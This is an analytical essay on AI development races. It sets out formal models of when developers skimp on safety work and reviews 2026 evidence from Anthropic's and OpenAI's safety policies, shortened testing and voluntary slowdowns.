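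Insurance can strengthen or remove this incentive. If a developer is liable for all the outside harm and buys full cover at a premium 20% above the expected payout, the safety programme would cut its premium from $600 million to $300 million a year, provided the insurer checked the work and adjusted its price. The developer would save $320 million in total, including $20 million of its own expected losses, and its net cost would be −$220 million. But an insurer that could not judge the programme might charge the same premium either way. The developer would then save only $20 million, and its net cost would return to $80 million, the same as if it had no liability.

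Neither method works well for the largest harms. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Liability has a similar limit, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, puts Anthropic's market value at over $1.3 trillion.

A programme that costs $500 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000 would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year, twice its cost. Shareholders of a company worth $1.3 trillion could lose at most that amount, so the programme would save them about $130 million a year in expected losses, leaving a net cost of $370 million. Raising the legal penalty would not change that figure, because the catastrophe would already have made their shares worthless.

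## How large a cost must be to start a race

A developer has a reason to skimp on safety when the work costs it more than it gets back. It pays for a piece of safety work if

Δp·L + B > k·c·V + m.

The returns are on the left. Δp is the fall in the chance of a disaster. L is the developer's own loss in a disaster, which excludes any harm to outsiders that it doesn't have to pay for. B is any other return, such as extra sales. The costs are on the right. The work delays the developer by c weeks, each week of delay lowers its chance of winning the market by k, winning is worth V, and m is the money spent. (This k is unrelated to the k in the earlier formula for a lost lead.)

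As an illustration, if V is $500 billion, k is 0.5 percentage points and c is two weeks, the delay costs the developer 0.005 × 2 × $500 billion, or $5 billion. The highest audit fee assumed earlier, $4.8 million, is about a thousandth of that, and the high estimate for assessing a major release, $100.8 million, is about 2%. The earlier middle estimate for a two-week delay was also much lower, at $293 million, because it assumed that sales would return to their old path afterwards, whereas the $5 billion accounts for the chance that a rival takes the lead for good.

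Suppose a disaster would wipe out a developer worth $1.3 trillion, roughly Anthropic's market value. If the safety work costs $16.4 million and causes no delay, it pays for itself by lowering the chance of disaster by one in 80,000. If it also causes a two-week delay, which raises the cost to about $5 billion, it has to lower that chance by about one in 260. For a smaller incident that would cost the developer $400 million, the rough figure for the Hugging Face break-in, even certain prevention would repay only 8% of the $5 billion.

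The same condition gives the longest delay a developer will accept:

c < (Δp·L + B − m) / (k·V).

If the work lowers the chance of the $1.3 trillion disaster by one in 1,000 and has no other benefit, the limit is about half a week. If V is $50 billion instead of $500 billion, the limit is about five weeks. Whether a developer will skimp therefore depends on more than the size of the cost.

### How close the race is and how much the winner takes

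k depends on the developer's position and on how much a lead matters. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a contest in which each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. A developer with a probability p of winning then loses about κ·p(1 − p) of that probability for each month of delay. At Gan's value of κ, 0.075, one of three level developers loses 1.7 percentage points a month, or 0.38 a week. That is close to the 0.5 in the example, but it isn't independent support, because Gan chose κ to make the developers in his model race at an assumed speed.

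| Effect of a one-month lead on the odds | Three developers level | Six months ahead of two rivals | Six months behind two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.08 (κ = 0.075) | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| × 1.65 (κ = 0.5) | 25.6 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| × 2.72 (κ = 1) | 51 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

*Approximate cost of a two-week delay in billions of dollars, with V at $500 billion. Calculated from Gan's contest formula.*

In the top row, where a month hardly matters, delay costs a developer about the same whatever its position in the race. In the bottom row, a delay that would cost a developer level with its rivals $51 billion costs one with a six-month lead only about $1 billion. All the figures are proportional to V, so they would fall by nine-tenths if the winner's gain over the losers were a tenth as large.

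For some decisions, k may be negative. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also hold back so they can learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risk themselves.

A developer that cuts corners starts a race only if its choice makes rivals less willing to take precautions, which can happen through either side of the condition. A developer that skips two weeks of tests may draw level with the leader, which raises the leader's k in a decisive contest. Skipping the tests also lowers the leader's Δp. If a rival's model has a 50% chance of causing the disaster, the leader's precautions prevent only half as much risk as they would if the rival were safe.

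### A single choice of safety level

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of this problem. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth zero to everyone.

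Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than watching a rival win. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever this team wins, which happens one time in n. These effects balance when

s = μ/(e·n),

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity makes two teams completely safe and lowers the risk with five teams to 60%.

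If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must accept a safety level of s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff if it wins. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e before the runner-up gains by overtaking. If Δ is zero, the leader takes no precautions. In the two-team example, the teams' knowledge of one another's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

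The result depends on μ, the spread in the teams' capabilities divided by how much a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. If dropping them gained two months and the teams' capabilities were spread over six, μ would be 3. With two teams and full enmity, the risk would then be zero without information and 30% with it. The modest losses of capability and compute reported earlier for the best training methods and filters suggest a high μ, but delays of several weeks suggest a low one when rivals release models every seven weeks.

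### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety lowers a team's score but uses no money or chips. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of building artificial general intelligence first. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

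Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In the condition above, even an enormous L can have little influence on a firm's decision to race, because dropping out barely changes the chance of the disaster.

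The effect of extra resources also reverses at that number of firms. More resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work alongside its capability work, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A rule that limits chips could therefore make development less safe in a concentrated industry. The result depends on the reward for arriving first being very large, and on resources spent on safety or capability contributing nothing to the other. Training that improves both doesn't fit the second assumption.

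Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy as much compute as they want and ask what happens when its price changes. Each developer splits its compute between performance and safety. Performance grows with the compute spent on it raised to the power β. The odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

(safety compute)^α × (performance)^(−θ).

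θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Jensen and colleagues call this the safety tax, though it differs from the loss of benchmark points that usually goes by that name.

For identical developers, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β. If every developer's compute is multiplied by k, the odds of safety are multiplied by k raised to the power α − θβ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 9 to 1, a 90% chance of safety. If all compute doubles, the chance of safety rises to 91.5% when θ is 0.5 and falls to 88.3% when θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ, so the model doesn't establish whether higher chip prices would improve safety.

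In the model, a small subsidy to one developer can increase the danger, while a very large one makes disaster very unlikely. Rivals can no longer compete with the heavily subsidised developer, so it can spend its cheap compute on safety. This result assumes that the prize has a fixed size. If better performance were valuable in itself, the winner would have a reason to keep improving it. The findings come from solving the model numerically at many test points, so they are strong patterns rather than proofs.

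### Races that last many rounds

Real developers make these choices repeatedly and can see some of what their rivals do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. A safe developer pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a faster speed, s, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Successful strategies spread through imitation.

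In a short race with a large prize, developers who are all unsafe finish s times as fast as developers who are all safe, but they keep their gains only if they avoid a setback. As a group, developers therefore do better if all are safe when the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s. If they imitate one another, however, they end up safe only when that probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3s).

| Chance of a setback, if unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast | Better for the developers as a group | What they end up doing |
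|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in the middle range. That range is wider with more than two teams, because it is more likely that at least one team is unsafe and wins. When the prize is very distant, ordinary earnings matter more than winning, and safe strategies usually prevail.

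Their advice against regulating when setbacks are unlikely needs care, because they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else. In the main model, a setback hurts only the developer that caused it. Sharing the setback among the developers doesn't change the two thresholds in a short race. But the model would still favor going faster at a 20% chance of an accident that also killed bystanders.

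People playing a game of this kind also react to their opponents. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), safe development moved a player one step and unsafe development one and a half. Taste for risk, fear of falling behind, the opponent's moves and the player's own early habits all contributed to unsafe choices. Company boards have far more at stake than players in an experiment and more time to think, but the result suggests that a developer might skimp on safety even when the cost is too small to justify it on a strict calculation.

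*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that care only about profit would voluntarily limit how fast they develop AI. Each firm can set its speed anywhere from 0 to 1 and change it at any moment. Safety knowledge advances on its own at a speed g, which is less than 1. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

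Compare racing with pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. Racing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. If both race, each gains (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g)α. The outcome depends on where the risk from racing, expressed as a single constant hazard, falls relative to these two numbers:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing;
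- between the two, racing and pacing are both stable;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90% of the maximum speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms will pace themselves at much lower levels of risk.

In the middle range, two industries with identical costs and dangers can behave in opposite ways, depending on what each firm expects of the other. The threat of a future race can keep firms from speeding up, since each knows its rival would speed up too. This threat is less effective when firms hide their best models, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before anyone responds. In this range, the firms can sustain pacing only if new models become public soon enough.

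That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because of what firms can do with the information. In Armstrong's 2013 model each team chooses once, so learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm can respond to what it sees, which makes cheating less attractive. Frontier developers release models every few weeks or months, so the later model describes them better on this point. But it has just two firms, and they give up only time to gain safety knowledge.

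### A private prize and a shared risk

Gan's model combines the contest for leadership with a risk that all developers share. As in his model of compute allocation, three developers each choose what share of compute to put into capability research. One of them will win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys everyone's stake.

In the model, slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so an extra month of delay lowers the total risk. A racing developer accepts that month only if it lowers cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least

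N·r + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of everything the industry could earn. With three developers, r at 0.25% and π at one half, the first part is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. Under a rule that set the same research share for all developers to maximise their joint payoff, the month would be worth accepting for a reduction of only 0.25%. Developers acting alone demand a larger reduction because each counts only its own stake in the shared risk and fears losing the prize.

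| Scenario | Compute in capability research | Months to the endpoint | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead matters twice as much | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Lead matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Lead doesn't matter | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

*From Gan. The endpoint is AI that outperforms top experts.*

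Halving κ has a huge effect here, even though the cost of safety work doesn't change. But Gan assumes that racing developers put 50% of compute into research, then calculates the κ that would make them do so. He attributes to the contest whatever the other motives leave unexplained, so the model can't show that fear of losing the prize drives real developers. The contest's share also depends on the assumed starting chance of catastrophe. The contest accounts for 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if that chance is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%, averaged over the two orders in which he removes the causes.

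Gan also differs from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues on how much one careful developer can achieve. According to the University of Chicago's account of the latter's work, rivals should slow down if a firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's main case, one developer cuts its research share to 0.06%, but its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring. With a smaller prize, rivals might respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

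### Whether cheaper safety makes models safer

Models disagree about how much lowering the cost of safety work helps to prevent a race. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which developers can use a safety breakthrough to move faster. A new method lets them build the same system with less risk, or a more capable system with the same risk. Competition pushes them towards the second option and can erase the whole safety benefit. Drivers wearing seat belts may also go a little faster, but they usually keep most of the safety benefit because they aren't racing one another.

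The developers in Gan's model also keep most of the safety gain. If safety research became 25% more productive and nobody changed speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the developers respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66% and about a quarter of the improvement is lost. If all three must put 25% of compute into safety instead of 5%, they speed up as far as they can, but the risk still falls to 54%.

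In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes racing less attractive, because a firm gives up less growth by keeping pace with safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a reasonable developer in a hurry will spend more on safety as its capability research advances, if each further gain in usefulness is worth less to it than the last.

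Much of the disagreement comes from whether developers can choose their own safety level. Suppose a new method cuts safety work from two weeks to one, saving the developer $2.5 billion in the illustrative case. If the law requires a certain level of safety, the developer can release a week earlier without reducing safety. If the developer was about to drop the work, it may continue because of the saving. But a developer that was already doing the work voluntarily might use the extra week to train a more dangerous model. Modeling Cooperation adds that the safety benefit remains when developers are already pushing performance as far as they practically can, because they can't use the saving to push it further. Small improvements may therefore do the least good at developers that are already somewhat careful.

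### When every rival bears the same cost

The main objection to worrying about assurance costs is that a cost imposed equally on all rivals doesn't change their relative positions. In Gan's contest, only differences in arrival dates affect the odds. If every developer takes two extra weeks, each has the same chance of winning as before, and k·c·V drops out of the condition.

The developers still have to wait for the prize. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a two-week wait for a one-in-three chance of $500 billion costs about $190 million, compared with $5 billion in the illustrative case. This difference is a strong argument for common rules over voluntary restraint. Bueno de Mesquita points out that it could also explain why executives ask for regulation of work they could do voluntarily.

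A rule that applies equally to all developers can still burden some more than others. The EU's AI Act, for example, can cost careless developers more than careful ones. A rule can also be harder on small companies, since a $16 million assessment is trivial for Anthropic but could be serious for a new entrant. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents. Those critics may be right about a particular rule, but a safety law is also partly meant to make careless developers pay.

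Developers also still have a reason to cheat under common rules. If all developers agree to wait two weeks and one secretly doesn't, it gains as much as it would if there were no agreement. A rule that covers only audits doesn't remove the reward for speed either. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in his model, because the accord sets no limit on how fast developers may go.

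The argument is weakest when the rule does not cover some rivals. Suppose three equally advanced developers obey it and a fourth, three months behind, does not. (The best open-weight model was about that far behind in December.) If the three wait together, they stay even with one another, but their lead over the fourth shrinks.

| Effect of a one-month lead on the odds | One developer delays alone | All three delay together | Share of the loss that remains |
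|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.08 | $3.3 billion | $1.0 billion | 29% |
| × 1.65 | $24.6 billion | $2.5 billion | 10% |
| × 2.72 | $50.7 billion | $1.2 billion | 2% |

*Approximate loss to each developer from a two-week delay, with V at $500 billion. Calculated from Gan's contest formula, with the fourth developer keeping to its schedule.*

Under a common rule, the share of the competitive cost that remains equals the outsider's chance of winning divided by the combined chance of all the developer's rivals. The rule therefore removes most of the cost as long as it covers the strongest rivals. If the outsider were level with the other three developers, a third of the cost would remain. Repeated delays would also bring the outsider closer, so the tenth two-week delay could cost much more than the first.

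Foreign developers are the hardest to include. Jensen and colleagues note that countries may regulate too little to outcompete one another, which recreates the developers' problem among governments. Gan's model leaves foreign rivals out. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that the supposed race with China isn't a race and isn't worth running. If they are right, a Chinese developer's gain would hurt an American one by much less than V, and American developers would find a rule that covered only them almost as appealing as one that also covered Chinese developers.

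## Whether developers have cut safety work because of rivals

The racing models predict that a developer will skimp on safety when it has much to lose from delay and its rivals are close. Confirming this requires evidence that a developer weakened a safeguard it would have kept if its rivals had kept theirs. By that standard, competition has clearly shaped what developers promise, but there is less evidence that it has made them remove protections already in use. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work without waiting for an agreement.

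### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, published in September 2023, set capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against model theft by state-backed hackers is now only an industry recommendation.

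Anthropic gave rivalry as its reason, calling it "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen", so the company was preparing for future pressure rather than responding to a particular rival's launch.

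Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives flaws in the old policy as the main reason for it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next capability thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required security by then without pausing, "potentially for years", or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff had worked hard towards the previous standard because they could reach it, but the next one seemed abstract and daunting. The policy also put pressure on the company to judge its models below the thresholds, since admitting otherwise could have forced a very damaging pause. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure.

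Rivals are still part of Karnofsky's reasoning. He allows that slowing down might be right if the rest of the industry did the same, but he thinks some companies close behind would see a pause as an opportunity. He also expects that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and help competitors recruit and raise money. The main thing at stake is therefore time, and he doubts that more time would improve safety much.

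One commenter on his post calls the revision a meaningful breach of promise. Anthropic employees had told the commenter more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. But the commenter had also long argued that protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the standard before it had to meet it. A company that can't meet its own standard has to choose between a very long pause and a new policy. Competition makes the pause much more damaging to the company, but even a company without rivals might have chosen the new policy.

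The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. It started from strong protections, but Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that a footnote had let Anthropic lower them if a competitor reached a dangerous capability level without equivalent ones. Anthropic now starts from a lower level of protection and adds stronger protections if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place, and they had doubted that it would ever pause.

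An appendix to version 3.0 describes how Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protections reduce risk at least as much as theirs |
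| One competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

*"Highly capable" means, for now, able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.*

The table has no commitment to delay when a careless rival is level with Anthropic, the situation in which the racing models predict the most pressure to skimp on safety. This is strong evidence that rivalry affects how much delay the company will promise. It isn't evidence of what Anthropic would do in that position, since a company can be more careful than its policy requires. Anthropic (2026) has revised the policy several times since, most recently with version 3.4 in July.

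Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Eleven companies had adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's. If several now drop their promises to pause and offer nothing in return, that would be the kind of chain reaction expected from race dynamics.

### OpenAI's provision for risky rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own safeguards conditional on those of its rivals. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective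 than the rival's.

The provision does not mention costs, but a developer that used it could save time on building safeguards or win back sales lost to restrictions. A developer could also have motives other than competition. Once a criminal can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's filter prevents less harm, and a company that cared only about safety might move its staff to a more useful project.

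The provision that allows OpenAI to weaken safeguards is not evidence that it has weakened any. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to tell when it uses the provision and which rival it blames. In August 2026 it used the same framework to restrict work on Astra.

### Reports of shortened testing

The reports about testing come closer to showing a cut in safety work. The Financial Times report on OpenAI's shorter testing periods attributed the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI attributed it to more efficient testing, including automation. Both explanations could be true, because competition discourages a company from using the time saved by automation to run more tests.

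In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressed to fit a new set of tests for GPT-4o into a single week to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams. It presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests Google's schedule influenced the date. But the date could also have been an ordinary product deadline, and the reporting doesn't establish that the team would have had more time without Google's conference.

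In both reports, OpenAI shortened the tests to save time. Neither report suggests that it was trying to save money on staff or computing, which would make little sense when a day's delay can cost more than the whole assessment.

### Missing test results in China

Chinese developers publish very few safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the technology research firm SemiAnalysis. The study covered 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

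| Safety information published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A test result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A test result for that model, available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

*The second row is part of the first. The last percentage is calculated from the counts.*

These figures cover only what the companies published, and they may have run other tests privately. Publishing the results of a finished test costs almost nothing, so the expense can hardly explain why results are missing. The companies may have skipped the tests to save time or money, disliked the results, or seen no demand for them from customers or regulators. The count may also include many small or slightly modified models that a safety researcher would learn little from testing.

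The SemiAnalysis study is weak evidence about racing because it shows how much developers disclose, not whether they disclose less than they used to. If competition were the reason developers disclose little, disclosure should have fallen as competition intensified, or been lower for models released soon after a rival's. SemiAnalysis could check both by sorting the 857 releases in its study by date. Counting American releases the same way would also help, since a developer that publishes a long report on its best model may publish nothing on its minor ones.

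### Developers that slowed down alone

In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. OpenAI came close to proving him wrong that August, when it restricted Astra because of a threshold in its own framework. It stopped again in September.

Still, OpenAI had strong reasons to slow down even if it was no more cautious than its rivals. Continuing unchanged after the Hugging Face break-in risked more damage and more lawsuits. The pauses show that a developer will accept weeks of delay when the danger to itself is obvious, but they are weaker evidence of how it would respond to dangers that have not yet caused an incident.

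Anthropic's delay in November is a better test of whether developers cut safety work because of rivals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had taken several voluntary steps to slow down. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if necessary.

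If the model's release also slips by six weeks, the delay would cost about $880 million at the earlier middle estimate of $21 million a day. The staff cost is much smaller. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to alignment and related projects. At $150 an hour, 100 people cost $3.6 million over six weeks, not counting the value of the work they left.

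Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable successors. It has recently released a model every 51 days. If every release met that description, its capability researchers would be without the newest model for more than a quarter of the time.

Amodei calls the six-week pretraining pause "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The pause is therefore evidence against the strongest version of the race hypothesis, that no developer ever voluntarily gives up part of its lead. But outsiders can't check whether the run would otherwise have started in November, and late chips or an unfinished design would have caused a similar delay. Anthropic had also just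 raised $81.3 billion, which made waiting easier.

A developer that delays for six weeks may still race the rest of the time. Amodei's essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's careful practices attract staff and rivals adopt those practices to compete for recruits. He says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence and leading others to do the same. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against its own interests.

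Safety work has grown along with the companies. OpenAI now monitors far more of its internal training, and Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on October 6 the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. The system was one of the non-binding goals that version 3.0 introduced, so dropping the promise to pause did not stop Anthropic from finishing difficult safety work.

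A developer's safety spending can grow while shrinking relative to its business. Anthropic's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 was about seven times its revenue for all of 2025. If its safety spending had tripled over the same period, safety's share of revenue would have fallen by more than half. Anthropic estimated that safety took 6% of its research compute, but the estimate covers a single week, so it can't show whether that share is rising or falling.

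### Calls for a common pace

Developers increasingly ask for limits that would bind them all. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads. It said a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). It also said training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, so developers would be tempted to cheat secretly. OpenAI wanted democratic governments to set the rules and said no single company or interest group should decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

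By September, executives at both companies were calling for slower progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter in July asking the US government to pace AI development. He later wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Next Web reports that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist.

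In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei proposed three steps, of which Anthropic committed to only the first on its own:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

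After reading Anthropic's prospectus in October, Mowshowitz concluded that the company would not slow down beyond the first step unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced a delay that went further than he had expected. The company now accepts some delay on its own but holds that, for most of the slowdown, its competitors must slow down too. Amodei still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable".

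These calls are better evidence that executives feel pressure to race than that they have resisted it. A developer that would like to be more careful but fears losing its lead has good reason to ask for a common rule. So does a company that wants credit for caution without acting on it, since asking requires little of the company until a government agrees. Williams and Freund had argued earlier that a company that blames a collective action problem for its weaker promises should push harder for regulation. Amodei's November essay, which outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and speed limits, is at least consistent with that.

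Developers take a legal risk if they agree to slow down without government involvement. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Competition law generally treats an agreement to hold back a product as harmful to customers, even if the companies have a good reason. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work need not wait for one.

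The suit may fail, but the threat of litigation makes companies more cautious about sharing release dates or agreeing to wait. It doesn't prevent a developer from slowing down on its own, as Anthropic did, or from supporting a law that applies to everyone. Antitrust risk can therefore explain why developers haven't privately agreed to slow down, but not why one would weaken its own safeguards.

### Which costs developers cite

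When developers resist a safeguard, the most common concern is delay. Karnofsky objected to a pause that might last years, and the reports about testing concern launch dates. OpenAI has complained that its own restrictions cause delays and put it at a competitive disadvantage.

Anthropic's data retention rule may be the clearest case of a company changing a safeguard under pressure from lost sales. After many customers declined to use Fable 5, Anthropic suspended the rule for eligible customers until it had a replacement that still scans for misuse. The suspension temporarily reduced protection, but Anthropic still aimed to detect misuse.

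At least one dispute was over compute, when OpenAI's superalignment team could not get the chips it had been promised. None of these cases was about auditors' fees, the price of running tests or lower benchmark scores. That fits the earlier estimates, in which a two-week delay cost far more than assessing a major release. Cheaper tests would therefore do little to prevent cuts unless they were also faster.

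### Separating rivalry from doubts about a safeguard

Developers often cite both rivalry and doubts about a safeguard's effectiveness. Karnofsky argues that a unilateral pause would help competitors and achieve little, and either reason could have been enough to change the policy. In the earlier condition for when safety work is worthwhile, doubts about a safeguard lower Δp, the reduction in the chance of a disaster, while rivalry raises k, the loss from each week's delay. A rival's careless release can do both, and OpenAI's provision is based on that assumption.

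Two studies of racing come close to separating the effect of rivals from other reasons for cutting safety work, but neither measures a real company's decision. The experiment on falling behind tested how players respond to an opponent in a game where the researchers set the risks, so nobody had to argue about whether a safeguard worked. Gan's model separates the contest for leadership from other motives, but he chose the strength of that contest to reproduce an assumed speed.

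The most useful data would be dated records of safety decisions. For each release, a developer could record its planned and actual testing time, which tests it dropped, and why. It should write down the expected benefit of each test before it knows what rivals are about to do. Researchers could then compare releases that followed a rival's surprise launch with releases that didn't. A surprise launch increases what a developer loses by delaying, but it shouldn't change the value of testing whether the developer's own agents obey instructions. If developers cut those tests after surprise launches, rivalry would be the likely cause.

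One company would take too long to produce enough releases to show whether a rival's surprise launch shortens testing. Suppose testing periods vary with a standard deviation of ten days and a surprise launch shortens them by five days. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need about 63 releases that followed a surprise launch and 63 that did not. If releases were split evenly between the two groups, Anthropic would need 18 years to produce that many at its recent pace of about seven a year. Five developers releasing at the same pace would need about three and a half years.

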